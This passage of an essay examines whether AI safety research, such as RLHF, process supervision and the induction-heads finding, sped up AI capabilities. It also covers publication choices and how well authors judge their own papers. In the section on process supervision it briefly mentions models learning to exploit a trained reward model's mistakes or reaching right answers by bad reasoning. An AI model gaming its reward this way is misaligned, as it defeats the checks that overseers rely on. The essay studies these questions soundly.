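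The strongest testimony for Habryka's side came later from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *What just happened?* quotes him on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with RLHF. He had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His initial doubt also counts against the idea that everybody was about to use RLHF.

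Sparrow's history also complicates the claim that others would have done the work. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, led the project. According to *What just happened?*, the people most likely to build such a chatbot if OpenAI did not were also researchers with safety motives who told themselves that someone else would do it. Christiano had said that, without him, John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if others had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial use. If so, the work was less inevitable than each of them thought.

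Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits before calling the overall effect negative. This is right, but if having RLHF a year early gave safety researchers a useful extra year, it also gave companies an extra year to build products with it.

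### Whether to avoid capability gains altogether

In another online discussion after ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued with Dan Hendrycks, who had helped write the questionnaire for safety papers. Christiano said that avoiding all safety work with capability side effects would be a bad strategy, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He roughly estimated that if 10 per cent of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects of their work, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent.

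Hendrycks agreed that research should aim to improve safety relative to capabilities, but he did not trust researchers to judge this case by case, because they are uncertain, compete with one another, have strong incentives, and are prone to motivated reasoning. He wanted them to aim for minimal capability side effects as a rule of thumb, even if it sometimes excludes a good project. He cited InstructGPT as an example of the harm this rule is meant to prevent, saying it had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and sent billions of dollars into the race to build advanced AI.

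Christiano proposed judging a project by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X measures how bad acceleration is. In his example, one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. The first is worth 1 and the second 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is below 9.

The formula also shows why Hendrycks wanted a rule. Suppose X is 4 and a researcher estimates the second project's side effect at 1 unit. The project then seems to be worth 10 − 4 = 6. If the true side effect is 3 units, the project is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the researcher should have chosen the safe one. A threefold error is easy to make when two informed people's estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of 2 to 16. But if the researcher's estimate was right, following the rule loses 5 units of value.

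They also disagreed about what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that false statements are a major obstacle to selling AI products, so even honesty research, which Hendrycks considers free of side effects, makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is different from general capabilities. He accepted that safer products may attract investment, but thought this effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. RLHF complicates this reply because it may have affected investment far more than it affected any benchmark.

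Christiano put more blame on how OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said Anthropic had trained a very similar system much earlier and used it for research without publicizing it. On this view, a company can do safety work that improves a product and still limit the acceleration by keeping quiet about it. Anthropic's managers could do that, but an author who publishes a method has no say in how other companies use it.

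He was more sympathetic to another restriction, that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner just to study their dangers. Such work speeds up AI more because it aims directly at capabilities, and like Hendrycks and Mazeika he thought much of it could wait. He thought safety-minded people had accelerated AI mostly by deliberately helping to train GPT-3, and much less by accident.

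### Process supervision and the alignment tax

In May 2023, OpenAI researchers reported a safety method that also improved performance, and they presented the improvement as an advantage for alignment. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the model only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right, so it can identify where a solution went wrong. Process supervision resembles the invented team's method of checking each step.

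Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A language model based on GPT-4 then produced many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the one it rated highest. With process supervision, it picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. On recent science and mathematics exams, process supervision scored 72.9 per cent and outcome supervision 63.8 per cent.

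Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for the right answer may learn to reach it by any means. The performance a developer gives up by using a safer method is called the alignment tax. Process supervision improved performance, so they describe its tax as negative. They hoped this would lead more developers to adopt it, which would be good for alignment.

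*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the same experiment among techniques for making existing models more capable, with a gain of about 8 per cent. Both descriptions are accurate. Lightman and colleagues discuss only the benefit of the gain, which is that developers who would otherwise use a less safe method may switch because of it. The gain also makes AI more capable sooner, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

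They also had better evidence for the gain in performance than for the gain in safety. Their experiments measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. They chose not to use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not test whether process supervision makes a model reason more honestly. For that claim they relied on argument and on earlier research, in which process supervision had reduced the number of correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

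*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) later questioned part of the safety argument. It points out that a reward model that judges steps is itself trained, so a system may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It proposes checking steps with ordinary programs instead. The paper promotes a rival method, but the objection is sound, and people had already made it about RLHF.

Whether an alignment tax is negative also depends on the comparison. In an invented example, a base model scores 60 for usefulness, RLHF for helpfulness alone raises the score to 72, and RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness raises it to 70. The safer model has a tax of −10 compared with the base model, but a tax of 2 compared with the model trained for helpfulness alone, so a company that cares only about sales would still leave out the harmlessness training.

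A commenter makes essentially this objection to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which presents RLHF as a safety method so useful that every leading laboratory had to adopt it. The essay's authors reply that RLHF inherently improves both safety and capabilities. The InstructGPT results fit the objection better, because that model usually followed instructions even when they were harmful, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

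Many alignment researchers accept capability gains in practice. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded researchers, in which about 70 per cent disagreed with the claim that alignment research should not be done if it might also advance capabilities. Respondents overestimated their colleagues' opposition to such work. The survey measures what researchers consider acceptable, but most of them have a professional interest in the answer.

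### What evidence could settle

How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT is the easiest of these questions to test. A company could train two chatbots from the same base model, one with imitation alone and the other with both imitation and RLHF, and randomly assign new users to one of them. It could then compare how many people kept using each chatbot and how often each produced unacceptable responses. This would show whether imitation works "nearly as well" for a product, though it would not recreate the public's surprise in 2022.

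Replaceability is harder to check, though emails and project plans from 2020 to 2022 would show which companies were working on something similar and why. Economists could better estimate how investment affects the pace of research, but they probably couldn't settle the question. The overhang argument is even harder to check because it concerns how fast later progress would have been if earlier progress had been slower. *What just happened?* objects that safety researchers have used this argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, which leaves few obstacles to slow progress later.

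Researchers can partly check whether the promised benefit arrived, because Christiano's case for RLHF rested on the research that would follow it. *What just happened?* concludes that, to a first approximation, this next step never came. Its author knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to find more principled ways for people to supervise systems they cannot fully judge, and neither went very far. He says Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. A defender of RLHF could count this as the next step, since Christiano had wanted AI systems to help with the judging. The two sides would have to agree on what the follow-up research was supposed to achieve before they could settle whether it happened.

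Experiments cannot settle how much safety progress is worth a week's acceleration, the X in Christiano's formula, or how cautious a researcher should be when a mistake would harm everybody. Habryka and Christiano could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the work was worth it. The dispute over Hendrycks's rule is partly factual, because it depends on how badly researchers misjudge the side effects of their own work.

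*What just happened?* mainly complains that people with a strong interest in whether accelerating AI was bad for the world could always find some scenario in which their work helped. The author does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad. He includes himself in the criticism, and recalls voting down a critical post because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He gives Christiano some credit for publishing a retrospective at all, though he finds it defensive. He quotes Irving, who later moved to a government institute. Irving thought the arguments for safety work inside AI companies were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

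Researchers get little reward for withholding their ideas. A commenter on *What just happened?* recalls that in early 2023 his research group discussed several ways to make language models better at acting on their own. The group published none of them because they seemed likely to advance capabilities, and it later had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

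## Interpretability findings used to design a new language model

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its output. Unlike RLHF, which companies could use directly in a product, it often produces only knowledge about existing models, which other people may then use to build more capable ones. In 2022, for example, a group based mainly at Stanford used a finding from Anthropic to design a competitor to the transformer.

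### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied how transformers continue a pattern from earlier in the same text in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. For example, a model should predict "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

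Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, called an induction head, finds the earlier token that followed "cat" and makes the model more likely to repeat it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training.

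Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads in more than 50,000 trials. Switching off induction heads in small models sharply reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

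In one experiment, they changed the architecture. An ordinary transformer needs two layers to form an induction head, but their version needed only one because it matched each token partly by the token before it. They did this to test their hypothesis, but it also showed that a designer can build part of the mechanism into a model.

They hoped understanding neural networks would help people be confident that the networks are safe. Their section on safety implications discusses abrupt changes in behaviour, models whose behaviour shifts with the context, and hidden optimisation inside a model. It does not discuss whether other researchers might use the finding to build more capable models, although the paper notes elsewhere that in-context learning is a capability the field is excited about.

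### From two small tests to H3

Less than ten months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, presented an architecture called H3. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. H3 is a state space model, which instead keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token:

new summary = A × old summary + B × new token

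Here A and B are matrices of learned or fixed numbers. H3 needs only slightly more than twice the computation to process a text twice as long. But earlier state space models were clearly worse than transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

The researchers used two small tests. In the induction head test, a model reads 30 tokens and has to recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then is given "a" again and has to output "2". Two earlier state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the first test and better but not perfectly on the second.

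Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do what these models could not. It computes three sets of numbers from each token, called Q, K and V, and combines them as follows, where ⊙ means multiplying number by number:

output = Q ⊙ long memory(short memory(K) ⊙ V)

In the example, the short memory still holds "a" when "2" arrives. Multiplying them stores "2" in the part of the long memory reserved for "a". When "a" appears again, Q selects that part and the model answers "2". The short memory records the previous token, as does the first of the two attention heads that Olsson and colleagues described.

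The table also gives each model's perplexity on web text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | | |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
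| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | |

At about 125 million parameters, H3 alone came close to the transformer, and the hybrid with two attention layers beat it. Fu and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters, which reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

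### How much H3 owed to interpretability

Fu and colleagues write that work by Olsson and colleagues inspired their tests, and that research into the mechanisms of transformers informed H3's design. They also credit linear attention, an approximation of attention that takes less compute, as the loose basis for H3's overall form, and a 2016 paper as the source of the associative recall test. Much of their paper is about a faster training algorithm based on classical signal processing, which is unrelated to induction heads.

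So the tests could have existed without Anthropic's finding, but the finding gave designers a reason to think that such simple tests matter for real language. Without it, a designer might have tried the 2016 test and dismissed a poor score as unimportant.

The results only partly support the idea that the tests were essential. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tests but worse on web text. Without attention, Gated State Spaces was 3.0 points behind H3, but the gap was only 0.2 when both models had two attention layers. The tests were therefore most useful for building a model without any attention. A developer willing to keep a little attention could get nearly the same result from Gated State Spaces, which failed the tests, and its designers had already tried combining it with attention.

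### What became of the architecture

Magdalena Wache described the case in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* in September 2023. Before this case, the worry that interpretability might advance capabilities had been mostly theoretical to her. She also pointed to Hyena, a successor to H3 whose authors wrote that their work would not have been possible without, among other things, research on the mechanisms of transformers. Wache thought neither paper would bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

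Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. He knew of other authors who had credited interpretability for a capability advance, but he knew of no such advance that had reached the best models. He added that because so few advances last, each case gives little evidence, but a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

About three months later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a much stronger state space model. Dao had been one of the H3 paper's two lead authors. Mamba combines H3's design with another standard component and lets the input determine what the model retains. Gu and Dao explained the need for this with two examples, one of them a version of the induction head test. Their model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

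H3 did not last. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Gu and Dao, reports that H3 noticeably underperformed transformers. But it also reports that large hybrid models from developers including NVIDIA and Tencent now use layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, and match pure transformers at much higher efficiency. Wache was right about H3 but too pessimistic about its type of architecture, although transformers are still the industry standard.

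Only some of this success traces back to H3. Gated DeltaNet grew out of linear attention, as did RetNet and RWKV, two other alternatives to the transformer from 2023. Several groups were looking for a replacement for attention that needed less compute, and some would probably have found one without the finding about induction heads. That finding may have sped up the Mamba line by some months, but nobody seems to have studied this. A delay to one line would also have mattered less while others were advancing.

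H3's short memory is the part most clearly linked to the finding. Later models kept it as a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) tested two families of models with and without this convolution. Adding it raised recall by about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than any other component did, but in one family the gain was only about 0.13 when the models with and without it were both well tuned.

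Lahoti and colleagues have since made the component optional in Mamba-3. In their ablation, the model's perplexity was 15.72 without it and 15.85 with it. However, their new update rule already mixes each input with the previous one, so the model still does something similar without the component.

Researchers have also kept using the tests since H3. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses associative recall to work out how dividing a Mamba-2 layer into several heads affects its memory. Recall is still a weakness of these models. On a test of extracting facts from semi-structured text, Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and a transformer scored 48.9, while a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5.

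### What the Anthropic researchers could have foreseen

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues could have guessed that someone might use their finding to design a better model. Hendrycks and Mazeika's devil's advocate question, which asks how a project could hasten capabilities, might have prompted them to write down that guess. But they would have had little basis for estimating the size of the effect. To do so, they would have needed to know that another group was trying to explain the failures of state space models, that induction heads would lead to a useful test, and that Mamba would follow.

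Olsson and colleagues had much less information than Christiano had about RLHF at OpenAI. Even Wache and Chan, who could read the H3 paper, did not expect the architecture to matter much. If Olsson and colleagues had thought more carefully in 2022, they would probably have listed more possible uses but still not have made a reliable forecast.

Neel Nanda, one of the authors, later wrote that he was concerned about direct effects on capabilities and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought it was too hard and paralysing to worry about fundamental insights that someone else might build on. This is reasonable for an individual author, although induction heads did advance capabilities in this indirect way.

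### Whether to publish

Nanda wrote this for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), an essay by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. Mechanistic interpretability, which includes the work on induction heads, is the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a model. Concern about H3 among safety researchers on Twitter helped prompt the essay.

Hobbhahn and Chan first argue for publishing, because alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and newcomers without connections can't build on work shared privately. Publishing also brings criticism, makes researchers explain their work more carefully, and attracts academics to the field.

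Understanding a system better usually makes it easier to improve. An interpretability finding can contain a better design, suggest one to somebody else, or help developers test their changes faster. Induction heads were a core motivation for two recent capability papers, as their authors confirmed to Hobbhahn and Chan. Nobody can take back a finding once it is widely published, and most machine learning researchers who read it will care more about capabilities than about alignment.

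Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few other capability gains from interpretability, but they did not find this reassuring. They suspected that interpretability was still too weak to help anyone much, and that tools good enough for alignment would be equally good for capabilities. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a run of harmless publications would be little evidence that the next one would be harmless.

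Some later evidence of such gains comes from *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, in which Christopher Potts of Stanford credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Researchers had studied attention sinks, for instance, tokens that receive a great deal of attention without being especially informative. Potts concedes that much of this analysis may have been informal, so it is weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability in particular. He also wants researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to improvement. For those who do, a more capable model may be the purpose of the research rather than a side effect.

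Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case whether to publish. They say a researcher with a foundational insight should first show it to a few trusted people, while someone who has found another example of a known mechanism can publish freely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute preferred a large community that shares its findings internally and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, thought people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

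In the comments, one reader argued that publishing helps safety in relative terms, because few people work on interpretability and many work on capabilities. This is convincing if each field mainly uses its own findings, but less so for a finding like induction heads, which capabilities researchers can use too. Another reader doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities, and thought this often became clear only years later.

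Another argument for openness is that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use and correct them. One commenter quoted a writer who would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Six months is a large speedup, well above even Habryka's estimate for the effect of ChatGPT, and it is worth accepting only if people use the tools to make models safer.

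Keeping the discovery of induction heads private would also have hindered interpretability research. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models fell to chance on a pattern-learning task when researchers switched off their induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) worked out mathematically how the mechanism forms during training. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that similar behaviour needs longer contexts to emerge in Mamba than in transformers.

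Hobbhahn and Chan's advice would have called for caution with induction heads, since the finding was foundational. But a small circle of alignment researchers might not have foreseen H3 any better than the authors did. Researchers designing state space models were the most likely to see how the finding could be used, and a circle meant to limit capability gains would have had good reason to exclude them.

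## How accurately authors rate their own papers

Hobbhahn and Chan advise deciding case by case whether to publish. This works only if researchers can judge their own findings reasonably well. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing authors' forecasts of capability side effects with what happened. The closest evidence comes from forecasts that are easier to score, such as whether a conference will accept a paper or whether a clinical trial will succeed.

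### Forecasts of success

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021. Four days after the deadline, they asked authors to estimate the chance that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers, and told them it had accepted about 21 per cent of submissions over the previous four years. They received 9,907 estimates, covering 6,278 of the 9,034 submissions. The median estimate was 70 per cent, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8 per cent of papers.

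Authors who estimated their paper's chance of acceptance at 35 per cent or less were fairly accurate, but few gave estimates that low. Above 35 per cent, papers with higher estimates were no more likely to be accepted. In more than 5 per cent of the responses, authors put the chance at 100 per cent.

Rastogi and colleagues compared the forecasts with the outcomes using the Brier score, on which lower is better. An author who answered 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, and one who repeated the 21 per cent given in the question would score about 0.20. Men averaged 0.40 and women 0.44. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review papers averaged 0.36, and those it had invited to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33. Experience of the process seems to help, but even the more experienced groups would have scored better on average by giving either fixed answer than by judging their own papers.

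Authors may have overrated their papers for reasons other than vanity. They knew their own paper in detail and had read almost none of the 9,000 others, so they may have underestimated the competition. Some may also have exaggerated in case a reviewer or co-author saw their answer, although Rastogi and colleagues had promised them privacy. The survey received only about a quarter of the possible responses, but 27 per cent of the responses were about papers that NeurIPS later accepted, so weak papers were not especially common among them.

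Medical researchers are also too optimistic about their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials what they expected to happen.

| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit on the main outcome | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
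| Trial recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Trial finishes on schedule | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The leaders' forecasts were no more accurate than always answering 50 per cent, and were much less accurate on recruitment and timing. But the leaders had some idea which treatments would work. In pairs of trials where one succeeded on its main outcome and the other did not, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about three-quarters of the time.

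Benjamin and colleagues also asked how likely severe adverse events were to exceed a set rate, which is the closest parallel to forecasting a capability side effect. They do not report how accurate these forecasts were, because trials report adverse events too inconsistently. Unlike clinical trials, most AI papers do not routinely look for side effects, so anyone who wanted to score their authors' forecasts would first have to measure the side effects.

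### Why a ranking can be right when the ratings are wrong

Authors do better when they compare their own papers with one another. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, authors who had a preference had ranked the accepted paper higher 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

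A comparison removes any exaggeration that applies equally to both papers. Suppose an author's three papers have a 40, 25 and 10 per cent chance of acceptance, and the author adds 40 points to each. The resulting estimates of 80, 65 and 50 per cent are far too high, but the order is correct. If b is the author's bias, then

(chance₁ + b) − (chance₂ + b) = chance₁ − chance₂

This doesn't work if the bias differs between papers. If the author adds 40 points only to the weakest paper, because it is a pet project, that paper ranks first with 50 per cent.

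Co-authors often disagree about their joint papers. When both ranked one paper above another, they chose different papers 32 per cent of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively. A rough calculation gives a less gloomy picture. Suppose one paper really is better, and each co-author independently picks it with probability p. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so

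2p(1 − p) = 0.32, which gives p = 0.8

Authors would then be right four times out of five. Conference decisions would be right about 77 per cent of the time, given how often they differ from the authors' rankings. But co-authors talk to each other and may share mistakes, in which case each author is right less than four times out of five.

The disagreement is also a reason to ask co-authors separately about side effects. A joint impact statement gives one answer even if one author expects no effect and another is worried. Separate answers would take little extra time and would show readers how uncertain the team is.

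### The ranking experiments at ICML

In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors to rank their own papers just after the submission deadline, and told them that the rankings would not affect any decision. They received rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors. On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the authors' favourite papers 4.80 on average and their least favourite 4.50. The gap is small, but ICML accepted 38 per cent of the favourites and only 26 per cent of the least favourites.

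Authors were also fairly realistic about how well their rankings would match the reviews. On average, they estimated a 36.6 per cent chance that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as high as their highest-ranked one, and this happened to 42.2 per cent of them. They were overconfident, but by far less than NeurIPS authors were when forecasting acceptance.

Su and colleagues used the rankings to correct review scores. Say four papers by one author have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second. The correction, called the Isotonic Mechanism, finds the scores closest to the originals that fit the author's ranking. It replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, which gives 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

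To test this, they picked one review of each paper at random, corrected its score and checked how well the result predicted the average of the paper's other reviews. The squared error fell by 19 to 23 per cent, depending on how they combined rankings from several authors. Some of this improvement may come from the averaging alone, because averaging two noisy scores can bring both closer to the truth even if the author ranked the papers at random. The difference in acceptance rates is cleaner evidence that authors know something about their papers.

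In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers over 16 months. Accepted papers that authors had ranked highest averaged 27.4 citations, against 13.8 for those ranked lowest. Among rejected papers, the averages were 12.4 and 6.4. Authors' rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had at least one author who had ranked them first.

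A few highly cited papers raise the averages, which makes authors look more perceptive than they usually are. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those their authors had ranked highest and 6 for those ranked lowest. Authors may also work harder on the ideas they like best. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding self-citations, but a favourite paper can still gain citations from more talks and better code.

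Citations matter here because they partly measure whether others build on a result, and a paper's side effect on capabilities often depends on that. The accepted papers that authors ranked highest also had more than twice as many stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like. So authors seem to know something about which of their papers others will use, even if they can't foresee how, as with induction heads.

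This suggests that it is better to ask authors which of their projects has the largest capability side effect than whether a project has one. Suppose three projects bring AI progress forward by 3, 6 and 12 hours, and their author reports 1, 2 and 4. The author has understated every effect by a factor of three but can still tell which project needs the most caution. However, a ranking doesn't show whether even the largest effect is big enough to matter, or how one team's work compares with another's.

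### What happens when the rankings count

Su's team repeated the experiment at ICML 2024, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. In 2026, ICML started to use authors' rankings in its review process, though authors don't have to take part. Su and Su's *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* explains that area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, learn how far a paper's score differs from its corrected score, but not in which direction. If the difference is large, they can re-examine the reviews or find another reviewer.

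Weijie Su invented the method and is also ICML's integrity chair, so an outside evaluation would be useful. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) describes the rankings as a limited signal because they apply only to authors with more than one submission. In 2023, only 24 per cent of authors had more than one, but 77 per cent of papers had at least one such author.

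It is unclear whether authors will stay honest once rankings have consequences. In the 2023 survey, 59.4 per cent said they would probably give the same ranking if it affected decisions. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses several ways authors could manipulate their rankings. An author may favour papers on which they are first author, or a professor may promote a paper by a student who needs a job. If a paper seems certain to be accepted, its author may rank it low to help a weaker one. A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 is testing how the length of a ranking affects the results. In May, Su and colleagues expected to report findings later in the year, but none seem to have appeared yet.

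A ranking of capability side effects would have the same problem if a high rank led a conference to delay the release of a paper's code. Authors could most easily avoid the delay by giving the top rank to a paper whose code is already public. They would probably answer more honestly if the ranking only determined which paper received a second look.

### Why honest authors misjudge their own work

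Kunda's review of motivated reasoning describes an experiment in which people read an article claiming that caffeine is risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women did only when the article described the risk as serious.

The men who drank a lot of coffee were not sceptical of the article, which suggests that the women doubted it because they had something to lose if it was right. Hutmacher and colleagues warn about prior beliefs, and heavy coffee drinkers may have started with a better opinion of coffee, but that should have made the men sceptical too.

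The invented team also has something to lose, so it might write, "The gain in mathematics appears on a single benchmark and may reflect the format of its questions." This may well be true, but the team also measured the fall in false statements on a single test. If it did not look for flaws in that test, it applied a stricter standard to the result it disliked. A reader can check whether the team questions both results equally in the paper.

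People notice this kind of bias more easily in others than in themselves, which the psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues named the bias blind spot. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people see others, but not themselves, as biased by their existing beliefs. In *Biases in ecological research*, the scientists surveyed rated the risk of bias as much lower in their own studies than in studies by others in the same field. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists.

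An author with a blind spot might write, "Safety researchers can underestimate the side effects of their work, so we considered ours with particular care and believe they are negligible." This sounds conscientious but gives no evidence that the side effects are negligible. A conference that warns authors about bias may therefore get more sentences like this one without more accurate estimates.

*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* retested a finding of this kind from 2010, when Pronin and Kugler reported that people considered their own decisions and lives less predictable than other people's. The effect reappeared across three replications but was considerably smaller. It was weak or absent when the same people rated both themselves and others, perhaps because they noticed the difference between their ratings and corrected it.

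This experiment was about predictability, so we can learn little from it about how strong the blind spot for bias is. But it suggests that having authors rate a similar paper by another group alongside their own might be a simple remedy. The benefit may be limited, since the ecologists rated both their own studies and other people's and still favoured their own.

People also tend to judge their own conduct kindly. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, surveyed 11,050 researchers in Sweden. The survey first listed rules for good research practice, which included judging other people's research fairly and trying to avoid harm. About 44 per cent of respondents said they followed such rules more than others in their field, and fewer than 1 per cent said they followed them less. These answers are unlikely to be accurate unless a tiny group behaves far worse than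 everyone else. However, only a third of those invited took part, and conscientious researchers may have been more willing to reply.

Respondents also favoured their own field. About 29 per cent thought it followed good practice more than other fields did, and 8 per cent thought less. AI safety researchers may favour their field in the same way, and so may not notice a side effect that they would criticise in a paper from a company's product team.

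This kind of bias can affect how authors weigh openness against risk. A university team may write, "We release our code so that others can check our safety results, which we consider the responsible choice." Releasing the code also brings the team citations. A company may withhold similar code "to prevent misuse" and call that responsible too, though withholding it also protects the company's lead. Either decision may be right, but in both cases the authors have judged the option that benefits them to be the responsible one.

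### Important to reviewers, negligible as a risk

Authors who want a paper accepted have a reason to make its result look important. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, measured how boldly authors present their work in 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. A strong result deserves a strong abstract, which makes exaggeration hard to tell from justified pride, so the researchers had a language model write 30 new abstracts for each paper from its methods and results alone. The model wrote in the styles of different personas, including a sleep-deprived doctoral student and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

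Another model then compared the real abstract with each of the 30 and each time chose the one with stronger claims. An abstract that wins most of these comparisons is bold for its content. The scores depended little on the choice of personas. When Qiu and colleagues split the personas at random into two groups of 15, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.89.

Papers with a more visionary style received more citations and media attention, even after Qiu and colleagues took the peer reviews into account. This does not prove that bold writing causes success, because authors have some idea which of their papers others will cite, as the ICML rankings show, and may write more boldly about those. Still, authors who see bold papers do well have a reason to write boldly. Boldness rose sharply after 2023, largely because authors began using language models to help them write, so a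 bold abstract is now weaker evidence of what its authors believe.

When the same authors write about risk, they would prefer their work to have a small effect. The invented team might claim in its abstract that its method "works with any language model, needs almost no extra computing and improves reasoning across subjects". In its impact statement, the team might call the method "a minor change to existing training practice" and say it does not expect the method to affect general capabilities. Reviewers judge the paper mostly by its main text and may not compare the two passages.

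Such claims do not always conflict. A method that teaches a model to express uncertainty could be important for safety and add nothing to capabilities. Claims about breadth and cost are the ones to check, because other laboratories are more likely to adopt a method that applies widely and costs little to run, whatever its original purpose. Some authors in 2020 used breadth as a reason to say little about consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) found authors who wrote that consequences are difficult to discuss because they depend on the use case.

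The two motives affect different parts of the paper, so they do not cancel out. Compared with the impact statement, readers may learn more about capability side effects from the abstract, because authors have no reason to play down the same gains there. Authors may exaggerate in the abstract, so its claims are better treated as an upper estimate.

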